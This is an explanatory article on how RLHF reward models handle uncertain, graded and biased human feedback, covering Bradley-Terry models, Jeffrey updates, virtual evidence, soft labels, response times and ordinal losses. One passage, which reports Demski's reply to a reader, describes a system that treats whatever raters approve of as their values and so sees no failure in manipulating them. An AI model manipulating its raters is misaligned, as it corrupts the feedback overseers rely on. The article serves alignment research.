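# Uncertain and reinterpretable human feedback for training AI systems

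## What are uncertain feedback and reinterpretable feedback?

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgement. People called raters or annotators say which of a system's outputs they find better, and the developers adjust the system to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters are often unsure, and some of their mistakes lean in a consistent direction. Uncertain feedback includes a statement of how sure the rater is. Reinterpretable feedback is feedback whose meaning the learning system can revise as it learns how raters err. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), named both as aims in 2020. In its basic form, the standard method of training on human judgements provides for neither.

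### Learning from comparisons

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already answer questions and follow instructions. Second, they collect many comparisons, in each of which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and use them to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score. Third, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters' judgements reach the finished system only through these scores, so if the reward model mistakenly gives an answer a high score, training makes that answer more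 likely.

RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a model further after its first training on text. Lambert groups it with instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human judgement remains the main guide for tone, style and other qualities that a program can't check.

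Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give in a version with one extra parameter:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, meaning how good it is on some hidden scale, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow the rewards. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, a rater picks A 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% of the time when β is 3, and half the time when β is zero. Most developers use the plain version of the model, which sets β to 1 for every rater. They then search for the reward function that makes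 the recorded choices most probable. Only differences in reward matter, since adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes strong assumptions about people. It uses one reward function r for all raters, whatever their values or expertise. Only the difference in reward affects the odds of a choice, so the formula ignores the order of the answers, the time of day and the rater's mood. As long as β is above zero, raters are always more likely to choose the better answer, so the formula allows for careless mistakes but not for raters who are misled into preferring the worse answer. Some researchers give each rater a separate β, but Liu and colleagues point out that even this is restrictive, because the same person may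 judge some kinds of prompt reliably and others badly.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic question of whether the rater has a preference to report at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to do the same when judging political neutrality or emotional support. They grant that the problem mostly doesn't arise when raters compare a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one.

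### Noise and systematic bias

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, A is better, and each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking A. The chance that A fails to win a majority is then about 2 in 100,000. Mistakes like these are noise, and averaging many judgements cancels them out.

If 70 of the 100 raters instead like long answers and always pick the longer one, while the other 30 never err, the longer answer wins by 70 votes to 30 whenever it is worse. Hiring 1,000 raters from the same population would give 700 to 300, because averaging more votes doesn't remove a systematic bias.

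In the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1, a 70% share of the votes corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A reward model fitted to the first crowd's votes therefore scores A higher by 0.85, and one fitted to the second crowd's votes scores the long, worse answer higher by the same amount. Changing β does not help, because at any positive β the model expects the answer with the higher score to win most of the votes. It can fit 70 votes for the worse answer only by scoring that answer higher. Over many pairs, the reward model learns to favour length, and the system trained with it writes longer answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "verbosity bias" among the common sources of error in preference data, along with a confidence bias in favour of answers that are fluent and wrong.

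Checking each rater's accuracy may not separate the two crowds either. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, a rater who always picks it is right 70% of the time, the same as a noisy rater. The difference appears only when we pool each crowd's votes. The noisy raters' majority vote is nearly always right, while the majority vote of the raters who pick the longer answer is right in the same 70% of pairs as each of them alone.

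The favourable half of the example is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why real groups fall short of this. Even voters who never speak to one another share evidence, a language, habits of thought and perhaps a hot room, and anything shared that misleads one voter tends to mislead the others. Raters who work alone are in the same position, so their errors tend to coincide even though they don't influence each other's votes.

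Bias in raters' judgements may fail to average out even when the raters are uncorrelated. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider how a rater's state, such as sustained stress, affects their ratings. They let the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on that state, so the reward model learns from an average over the states the raters were in. When the states vary independently around a stable centre, their effect fades as labels accumulate. When one state is common for long stretches and pushes judgements one way, the effect remains, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured such an effect.

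In two collections of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies tended in one direction rather than scattering evenly. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and the mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had been spread evenly around each rater's real view, the mean would have stayed roughly the same. These changes don't show that the new verdicts are right, since inconsistent raters may also hold different views from consistent ones.

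*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes addressing random error by asking the same question more times and systematic error by asking a different question. Demski instead proposes keeping the answers and letting the learner revise its interpretation of them.

### Demski's premise

*Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) starts from the view that nobody can fully trust any piece of feedback. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations go wrong, and dictionaries can have misprints. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is a child learning to talk. The child hears speech full of errors, and the adults who correct the child cannot state most of the rules of their own grammar. The rules they can state have exceptions. No single source defines correct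 usage, yet almost every child learns it, including how to tell a mistake from a real word.

In statistics, a gold standard is a measurement that people agree to treat as the truth for a particular purpose. Basic RLHF treats human comparisons this way, since it counts the reward model that best predicts raters' choices as the best one. Demski asks how a system could learn without any gold standard. He remarks that this needn't alarm a Bayesian, who observes X and updates beliefs about Y. But the learner has to start with sensible beliefs about how X relates to Y, which here means how human judgements relate to what is good. If those beliefs are wrong, more data may not correct them.

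In a reply to a reader's comment on the essay, Demski gave a reason this matters for capable systems. The hypothesis that humans value whatever the feedback indicates is wrong, but it predicts the feedback very well, including corrupted feedback. A system that adopts this hypothesis has no reason to count manipulating its raters as a failure, because it assumes that whatever they approve of afterward is what they value.

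### The two aims

Uncertain feedback and reinterpretable feedback are two items on Demski's long list of requirements for a better kind of learner. Uncertain feedback means that people can give data in an uncertain form. They may still declare complete certainty ("if there ever is such a thing"), but the system should be able to learn a lot even when nobody is certain of anything. In Demski's example, a person labels an image as 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog, with the last 1% spread over everything else. Machine-learning researchers call this a soft label, and a learner given one can still decide later that the animal was a dog. Demski considers two formal ways to enter such statements, Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence, and finds that neither makes feedback reinterpretable.

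For reinterpretable feedback he wants a learner with "rich hypotheses about the meaning of feedback", which help it to spot corrupt judgements and to recover the information in imperfect ones. The contrast with ordinary RLHF is easy to see in symbols. Let r be the reward and m a rater model, that is, an assumption about how a rater's true preferences and beliefs produce the feedback. Ordinary reward learning settles on m in advance, normally the Bradley-Terry model, and searches for r. A Bayesian learner that can reinterpret feedback keeps both open:

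P(r, m | feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(m) × P(feedback | r, m)

If later evidence changes the learner's beliefs about m, the learner can reinterpret what every existing judgement implies about r without anyone collecting the judgements again. The difficulty is that different pairs of r and m can fit the same judgements. For example, "longer answers are better" and "raters overrate length" both fit the second crowd's votes.

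In Demski's first example, a system might learn that his feedback is worse right before lunch. The system could detect that his late-morning verdicts agree less well with his verdicts at other hours and give them less weight, in effect a lower β. If hunger also made him harsher, the system would have to correct for that bias as well as for carelessness. Either correction requires a record of the circumstances in which he gave the feedback. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets that outsiders can analyse often include timestamps, identify the rater less reliably, and usually contain nothing about workload or breaks.

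Labels can also remain informative after their categories turn out to be poor. Suppose people have sorted many foods into fruit and vegetables, and the system comes to regard the distinction as useless for both botany and cooking. The system should still learn from the labels. Calling a tomato a vegetable conveys something about how people eat tomatoes, and a system that treats the label only as an assignment to a discarded category loses that information. Demski makes the same point about lessons in formal English grammar, which remain informative after the system finds that the rules have exceptions and that the parts of speech are less well defined than the textbook claimed.

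People who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual, and sometimes mean that it is bad. People who say they don't understand a proposal often mean that they don't endorse it. Demski would have the system attach a set of possible interpretations to each piece of feedback and learn which of them applies. The words on rating forms can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Each rater can answer consistently from week to week, so a test of consistency would not detect the difference.

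Demski regards this last ability, learning a mapping from the feedback people give to what they really mean, as the general solution to the other two cases. Jérémy, who reviewed the essay in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, replied that it looks more like a restatement of the problem, because if no feedback is fully trustworthy, neither is the feedback from which a system learns the mapping. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and Demski hardly disputes it. He presents the essay as a research agenda and calls the lack of reinterpretable feedback a big failing of the system he sketches there.

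Demski (2021), in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains why uncertain feedback cannot replace reinterpretable feedback. Uncertain feedback lets people express the uncertainty they have, but people also have systematic biases, and untangling those takes reinterpretable feedback. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 70 raters who like long answers reports being 90% confident in the longer answer, and each of the other 30 reports being 90% confident in the shorter, better one. The average confidence in the worse answer is then 66%, compared with 70% in the plain vote. A learner that could reinterpret these reports might discover that "90% sure" means little from these raters when the two answers differ in length. It could not discover this from the reports alone, because a stated confidence covers only the doubts a rater is aware of.

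## How can a rater say how sure they are?

Suppose a learner gives answer A a 60% chance of being better than answer B, and a rater then reports being 90% sure that A is better. Two standard rules for updating the learner's probability give different results. Under one, the learner adopts the rater's 90% as its new probability, while under the other, it treats the report as evidence and combines it with its earlier 60%.

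### Adopting a probability or weighing evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published his rule in 1965, for cases such as judging the colour of a cloth by candlelight, where people grow more confident of something without becoming certain. In a Jeffrey update the learner sets the probability of the reported claim to the stated value and then brings its other beliefs into line:

P_new(x) = 0.9 × P(x | A is better) + 0.1 × P(x | B is better)

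Here x is anything else the learner has a belief about, such as whether the system that wrote A is good at chemistry. The new belief in x is a weighted average of the two beliefs the learner would hold if it knew for certain which answer was better. The probability that A is better rises from 0.6 to 0.9. It stays at 0.9 if the rater repeats the report, or if a second rater, working independently, also reports 90%.

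Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, works on odds. The rater reports a strength, meaning how many times more likely the things they noticed would be if A were better than if B were better. The learner multiplies:

new odds = old odds × strength

A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Evidence of strength 4 raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857. If a second, independent rater supplies evidence of the same strength, the odds become 24 to 1 and the probability 0.96.

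Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives a medical example in which the two rules give very different answers. A disease affects 1% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a result in the dark and is 80% certain that it was positive. The chance of disease is 12% after a Jeffrey update and 3% after an update on virtual evidence. The answers differ because only about 6% of all tests are positive. A Jeffrey update replaces that 6% with 80%, while virtual evidence of strength 4 (80 to 20) raises it to only about 20%.

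Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on what the report means. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement, and admits that this remains vague. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, propose going by the literal wording. In their running example, someone times a falling ball at 0.5 seconds, "plus or minus 0.05". This calls for a Jeffrey update if it describes where the true time probably lies, and for virtual evidence if it describes how far the stopwatch tends to stray from the true time. By the same test, "I'm 90% sure A is better" calls for a Jeffrey update, and "what I noticed is four times as likely if A is better" calls for virtual evidence. Munk and colleagues offer this only as a guideline. They also show that a stated probability can contradict the learner's own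 model, meaning that no extra evidence added to the model could have produced it. Virtual evidence never has this problem, because it enters the model as extra evidence.

Jeffrey updates are awkward for a large set of ratings, partly because the order matters. If one rater reports 90% and the next 70%, the learner ends at 70%, but if they answer in the opposite order, it ends at 90%. Virtual evidence gives the same result in any order. With Jeffrey updates, a rater who has no idea can also erase what the learner knew before. If that rater reports 50%, a learner at 0.6 moves to 0.5. With virtual evidence, having no idea counts as evidence of strength 1, so the learner stays at 0.6.

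### Counting the prior twice

Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, prefers virtual evidence for a different reason. A Jeffrey update is only as good as the stated probability, so the people giving feedback need to be confident that the learner should end up at 90%. He expects this to be a serious problem in practice. With virtual evidence, they need to say only which way the evidence points and how strongly.

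Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, compare the two methods and bring them into one framework. In a later version, which Jacobs quotes, they attribute the difference to how each method specifies the evidence. Jeffrey's rule needs the effect on belief, which depends on the strength of the evidence and on what the learner believed beforehand, while Pearl's method needs only the strength. A rater normally doesn't know those earlier beliefs, which favours Pearl's method.

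When asked how sure they are, people naturally give a probability rather than the strength of the evidence, and that probability already includes whatever they believed before they looked. Suppose the rater and the learner both start at 60%, and the rater moves to 90% after reading the answers. The rater's odds went from 1.5 to 9, so the reading supplied evidence of strength 6. If the learner uses the reported odds of 9 as the strength, it ends at 93% instead of 90%.

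The mistake is small with one rater but grows with each additional one. Suppose ten raters all know that A came from a newer system, and this makes each of them 60% sure of A before reading the answers. None of them notices anything useful in the answers, so each reports 60%. The learner also started at 60%, so these reports give it no new information. If it multiplies its odds by 1.5 for each report, its probability for A rises to 98.9%.

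Developers can reduce the problem by hiding anything that would give raters an opinion in advance. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators compare two responses without seeing model names, training methods or automatic scores. If a rater starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the odds they state after comparing the responses equal the strength of the evidence. But hiding this information doesn't remove beliefs that raters bring with them, such as the belief that longer answers are usually better.

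Multiplying strengths also assumes that raters reach their views separately. If a second rater agrees with the first for reasons of their own, their agreement adds evidence, but if the first rater convinced them, it mostly adds a check on the first rater's argument. A rating form would record "90% sure of A" in both cases.

A more thorough Bayesian would treat the report itself as data and compare how often raters say "90% sure of A" when A is better with how often they say it when B is better. If they say it in 45 of 100 cases where A is better and 15 of 100 where B is better, the report is three times as likely when A is better, so it has a strength of 3, whatever the raters meant by 90%. This requires a model of the rater, which makes stated confidence another kind of feedback that needs interpreting.

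### Soft labels

In practice developers do not train neural networks by applying either rule to one report after another. They turn the stated probability into a soft label and minimise a quantity called cross-entropy. For a comparison in which the stated probability for A is q and the model's current probability for A is p, it is:

loss = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this loss with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. It is negative when p is below q, positive when p is above q, and zero when they are equal. Training changes p to lower the loss, so p moves towards q from either side.

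In a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, p is σ(d), where d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B). The slope of the loss with respect to d is p − q. If the soft label q is 0.9 and the model's p is 0.6, the slope is −0.3 and training widens the difference. If p is 0.95, the slope is +0.05 and training narrows it. The slope reaches zero at d = ln(9), or about 2.2. With an ordinary label, q is 1, so the slope p − 1 never reaches zero. Training on that comparison keeps widening the difference, however hesitant the rater was, and only other comparisons or a deliberate limit on training can counteract or stop this.

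When several raters label the same pair, the model minimizes the loss by predicting the average of their stated probabilities. Reports of 90% and 70% give a target of 80%, in either order. Two reports of 90% give a target of 90%, so independent agreement doesn't make the model more confident. Treating the same two reports as virtual evidence would move a learner from 50% to 98.8%.

Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what p stands for. In the Bradley-Terry model, p is the chance that a rater picks A, so the right target is the share of raters who pick A. A stated confidence is a rater's estimate of the chance that A is better. If every rater is 51% sure that A is better, their average confidence is 51%, but all of them pick A, so the share is 100%. A developer who uses stated confidence as a soft label in a reward model therefore changes what the scores mean, perhaps for the better.

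### A test on images

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested whether stated confidence can replace extra raters. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and aeroplane. Earlier researchers had collected about 51 single-label votes for each test image and used the vote shares as soft labels. Collins and colleagues collected 6,200 soft labels from 248 people for 1,000 of these images, about six per image. They chose mostly images on which the earlier raters had disagreed.

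Each participant picked the most probable class and typed in a probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second class with its own probability, and they ticked any classes the image definitely did not show. If someone answered 70% truck and 20% automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% evenly over the classes the person had not ruled out. The researchers also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers might answer, because this had encouraged more representative responses in earlier work.

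The researchers then trained three standard image-recognition networks, five times each. Only 900 training images carried the soft labels under comparison, and the other 6,100 or so kept their ordinary labels. They scored the networks by cross-entropy (lower is better) on 3,000 other images, treating the earlier vote shares as the truth. Training only on ordinary labels gave 2.03. Labels from six people who stated their confidence did about as well as labels from 51 people who did not, scoring 1.37 and 1.33, each with a margin of 0.07. When the researchers trained on one randomly chosen person's label at a time instead of the average, the scores were 1.28 with the six people and 1.29 with the 51.

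With a single rater per image, networks clearly did better when trained on the rater's stated confidence than on the rater's vote. On images that the researchers had slightly distorted to fool the networks, the loss was 12.6 with stated confidence and 19.2 with votes.

Collecting the extra information took the median participant 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single vote. Six people at 32 seconds each take 192 seconds per image, while 51 people at 1.8 seconds each take about 92, not counting the training the earlier raters went through. Collins and colleagues say it is not clear that their labels have an advantage once total time is counted. The case for their labels is strongest where raters are scarce, as in medicine.

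A shorter form might change the trade-off between score and time. Labels built from only the top class and its probability scored 1.32, with a margin of 0.08, at an estimated 77 seconds per image for six people. The researchers did not time the shorter form separately, so they based this estimate on the assumption that each of the full form's five entries took a fifth of the 32 seconds.

They also tried to isolate the value of the stated probabilities by keeping each person's top two classes but giving each a probability of one half. The score was 1.30, compared with 1.28 with everything included. They conclude that the probabilities help, and most of their measurements differ in that direction, but the differences are smaller than the margins of error. Much of the gain may come from letting people name a second class. This matters when raters compare a language model's answers, because there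 are only two options and a confidence question adds only the number. But typing a number would add proportionately little time for a rater who has just spent several minutes reading two long answers.

### How well do people know how sure they are?

A rater is well calibrated if about 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence are right. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, often with general-knowledge quizzes, and have usually found overconfidence, especially on hard questions. Collins and colleagues cite this literature, including Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips's 1977 work, but argue that people can report their uncertainty reliably if they are questioned carefully, and that forcing an unsure person to give one label makes the problem worse. They also note that "50%" may not mean the same thing to everyone.

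The second part of their reply is stronger than it may look, because a learner can correct for uniform overconfidence. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time when claiming 90%, and A and B are equally likely to be better in such pairs. The report then has a strength of 7/3 instead of 9. A learner that was already 60% sure of the rater's choice should move to 78%, rather than the 93% it would reach by taking the rater at face value. But finding the 70% requires knowing which judgements were right. Developers can check answers about arithmetic or code, but there is no answer key for tone or tact. They can still compare raters with one another, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to estimate each person's reliability from such comparisons without asking how sure anyone is.

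Good calibration on average can hide a bias. Suppose a rater always claims to be 80% sure, but is right 95% of the time when the two answers are equally long and 65% of the time when their lengths differ. If the two kinds of pairs are equally common, the rater is right 80% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. But they are overconfident on the pairs where the difference in length misleads them.

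*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports a study in which human annotators and a language model acting as a judge compared pairs of stories for similarity to a reference story and gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. On the 69 sets of stories where the judge chose 5, it agreed with 97.0% of the human verdicts given with confidence 5 and 94.6% of those given with confidence 4, but much less often with verdicts from unsure humans. Where the judge chose 4, it agreed moderately often with unsure humans and only at the level of chance with confident ones. Higher human confidence therefore went with higher agreement only on the sets where the judge chose 5. The groups are small, and a verdict that agrees with a language model's may still be wrong. Neither this study, which uses confidence to examine a judge, nor the image study, which trains classifiers,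 tests a reward model for text trained on raters' stated confidence.

### Sure of what?

Confidence is also easy to confuse with preference strength. If answers A and B are identical except that B has a spelling mistake, a rater can be certain that A is better and also think that it is barely better. But when two answers give advice about drug doses and one would harm the patient, a rater who isn't a doctor has little idea which is better, even though the difference in quality is enormous.

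The basic Bradley-Terry model cannot represent these cases separately, because its probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward. A 90% chance of picking A fits a difference of 2.2 with β at 1, or a difference of 0.73 with β at 3. When β is fixed at 1, only the difference in reward can reflect the rater's confidence. If the rater is 99% sure about the spelling mistake and a developer uses that figure as a soft label, training pushes the scores 4.6 apart, as though the mistake ruined the answer. The rater who knows nothing about drug doses would report 50%, and training on that label would pull the scores of the safe and harmful answers together.

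Rating forms more often ask how strong a preference is than how sure the rater is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, people rated one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or the two "about the same". After exclusions, the researchers kept 821 judgements from 87 people. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if people picked their settled preference 80% of the time on each occasion, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The figure is rough because so few people repeated the task.

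The "slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. So stronger preferences are also more reliable in practice, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, even though strength and reliability are different things. But a test made up only of large differences cannot show whether a reward model judges small ones correctly.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) applies a similar filter to training data, except that the annotator is a small language model. With one pair of models, the larger one scored an average of 70.0, as judged by a separate reward model, when trained on the 30% of comparisons that the small model was most confident about. It scored 66.7 when trained on all the small model's labels and 65.7 when trained on human labels. This supports filtering by a model's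 computed confidence, but the human labels weren't filtered, so it doesn't show whether a person's stated confidence would work as well.

### Ties and "cannot judge"

A rater may have no preference because they compared the answers carefully and found them equally good, or because they can't tell which is better. If the rater found them equally good, a soft label of 0.5 teaches the learner that their scores are close by pulling the difference in reward to zero. If the rater can't tell, the learner should skip the comparison because there is nothing to learn from it.

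A form that offers only A and B can't record either of these answers, and it pushes people to answer questions on which they have no opinion, the habit described earlier. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* has four choices: A, B, "tie", and "both bad / cannot judge". Its instructions say that annotators need not force a preference. This is a clear improvement, but the last choice should be split in two, because someone who picks it may be sure that both answers are wrong or may not understand the question. The confidence scale in the story study has a similar problem. Its lowest score, 1, means that the two stories are equally similar to the reference, but an annotator could be entirely sure that they are.

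Even when raters report ties, training may not use them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* removes every comparison it predicts to be a tie, arguing that preference optimisation needs one response to be strictly preferred. This is true of standard preference optimisation with ordinary labels, but a loss that accepts soft labels can use a tie, and other losses are designed for graded scales.

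### What response times can add

Asking raters how confident they are takes time, and their response times may already provide some of that information. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on a finding from psychology that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. It considers a system that learns a user's tastes by asking a series of questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

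The usual mathematical account is the drift-diffusion model. While a person considers A and B, their leaning wanders randomly, with a steady drift towards the option they value more. The speed of the drift is the difference in reward, d. When the leaning reaches a threshold a on one side or the other, the person chooses. Higher thresholds make people slower and more consistent. If we ignore the times, the chance of choosing A is σ(2 × a × d), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β equal to 2a. The average decision time is (a/d) × tanh(a × d), where tanh is a curve that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With a at one half, so that β is 1, the model gives these values:

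| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time (evenly matched pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 92 |
| 3 | 95% | 60 |
| 5 | 99% | 39 |

When the difference in reward grows from 3 to 5, the share of choices for the preferred option rises only from about 95% to 99%, and a developer would need many repeated judgements to detect the change. The average response time falls by about a third. This fits the 2024 result that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals d/a. A learner can use this ratio even when a rater picks A every time and the choices alone put no upper limit on the difference in reward.

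*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the idea to other models of how people decide. It also notes that researchers can often use time stamps to recover response times from experiments that were not designed to measure them. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to teach reward models about preference strength without estimating the full distribution of times.

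In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), each rater has their own rewards and therefore their own drift. If 70% of votes go to A, everyone might mildly prefer A, or 70% of raters might strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. Response times could distinguish these cases even though the votes are the same, because under the drift-diffusion model, raters with mild preferences would be slow and those with strong preferences would be fast.

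All this depends on measuring the time spent deciding. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) separates it from non-decision time, the time a person needs to take in the options. For two product pictures, that may be a fraction of a second. For two long answers from a language model, it is the time needed to read them, which varies with their length and with the reader and could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding. Raters can also be fast without having a strong preference, because they click at random to finish early or always pick the longer answer without reading either. A learner that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would give their choices extra weight.

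## How do reward models learn from graded judgements?

Reward models learned from more than a bare choice from early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. Christiano and colleagues gave ties a soft label of 0.5 and left out the pairs that people declined to compare. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time:

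P(rater prefers A to B) = 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.05

As before, d is the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). However large d becomes, this formula never predicts that A will win more than 95% of the time, so one surprising answer has little effect. If d is 5 and a rater picks B, the plain Bradley-Terry loss has a slope of 0.99 with respect to d, so training pushes d down. Allowing for random answers reduces the slope to 0.11, because a careless click is now a likely explanation for the rater's choice.

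Developers of language models have since added grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" to their rating forms, but they have not settled on how to use them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the team behind Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded every comparison with a lower grade.

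### Four ways to use a grade

When a rater prefers A, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is −ln σ(d). Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a margin m from the gap:

margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the margin m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A gap of 3 on a "significantly better" pair gives the same loss as a gap of 0 would without the margin, so a higher grade requires a wider gap to reach the same loss.

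Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the grade instead:

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(d)

Multiplying a comparison's loss by m = 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. This gives the comparison more influence when it conflicts with others, but the loss does not specify how far apart the two responses' reward scores should be.

Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, turned each grade into a soft label p:

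soft-label loss = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for the four grades. The loss is the same as the one described earlier for stated confidence, except that the developer chooses the probability.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how a rater picks a grade. Developers have to choose the margins, multipliers or probabilities by hand, and choose again whenever the rating form changes. Their alternative is ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. It treats the rater as perceiving the gap with some random error and comparing the result with a set of thresholds. A perceived gap between t₁ and t₂ leads to "slightly better", one between t₂ and t₃ to "better", and one above t₃ to "significantly better". Anything between −t₁ and t₁ is a tie,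 and the same thresholds with a minus sign apply when B is better. If the random error follows the logistic curve, then:

P(significantly better) = σ(d − t₃)

P(better) = σ(d − t₂) − σ(d − t₃)

P(slightly better) = σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂)

The loss is the negative log probability of the rater's grade. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model, so the data determine how far apart the grades lie.

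Afsharrad and colleagues also tried two variants. One has asymmetric thresholds, so that raters can, for example, need a smaller gap to call B "significantly better" than to call A "significantly better". The other, the all-threshold loss, replaces the probabilities with a penalty for every threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of, so a mistake of three grades gets a larger penalty than a mistake of one.

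### The same comparison under each loss

Suppose a reward model scores A higher than B by 1 and a rater calls A "significantly better". The first two columns of numbers below give the loss and the size of its slope, which determines how strongly training widens the gap. The last column is for a different pair, with a gap of 3 and a rating of only "slightly better". The ordinal row uses illustrative thresholds of 1, 2 and 3.

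| Loss | Loss at gap 1, "significantly better" | Slope at gap 1, "significantly better" | Slope at gap 3, "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | 0.27, wider | 0.05, wider |
| Margin | 2.127 | 0.88, wider | 0.12, wider |
| Scaled | 0.940 | 0.81, wider | 0.05, wider |
| Soft label | 0.363 | 0.22, wider | 0.20, narrower |
| Ordinal | 2.127 | 0.88, wider | 0.61, narrower |

The slopes matter more than the loss values in the table, because the formulas measure different things and a higher loss does not mean a worse method. At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses have similar effects. By a gap of 3, the scaled slope on a "significantly better" pair has fallen to 0.14, while the margin slope is still 0.5. The margin loss therefore requires a gap of a certain size, while the scaled loss mainly gives the pair more weight.

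Even at the highest grade, a soft label of 0.95 widens the gap between the two responses' rewards less than the plain loss does, and it stops widening the gap at ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Soft labels can only weaken the effect of a binary label, so grading works by weakening it more for lower grades.

For the highest grade, the ordinal loss is identical to the margin loss with a learned margin, but the two differ at lower grades. With thresholds of 1 and 2, the ordinal loss moves the reward gap for a "slightly better" pair towards 1.5 from either side, whereas the margin and scaled losses widen it indefinitely. A soft label of 0.75 also moves the gap towards a fixed value, 1.1.

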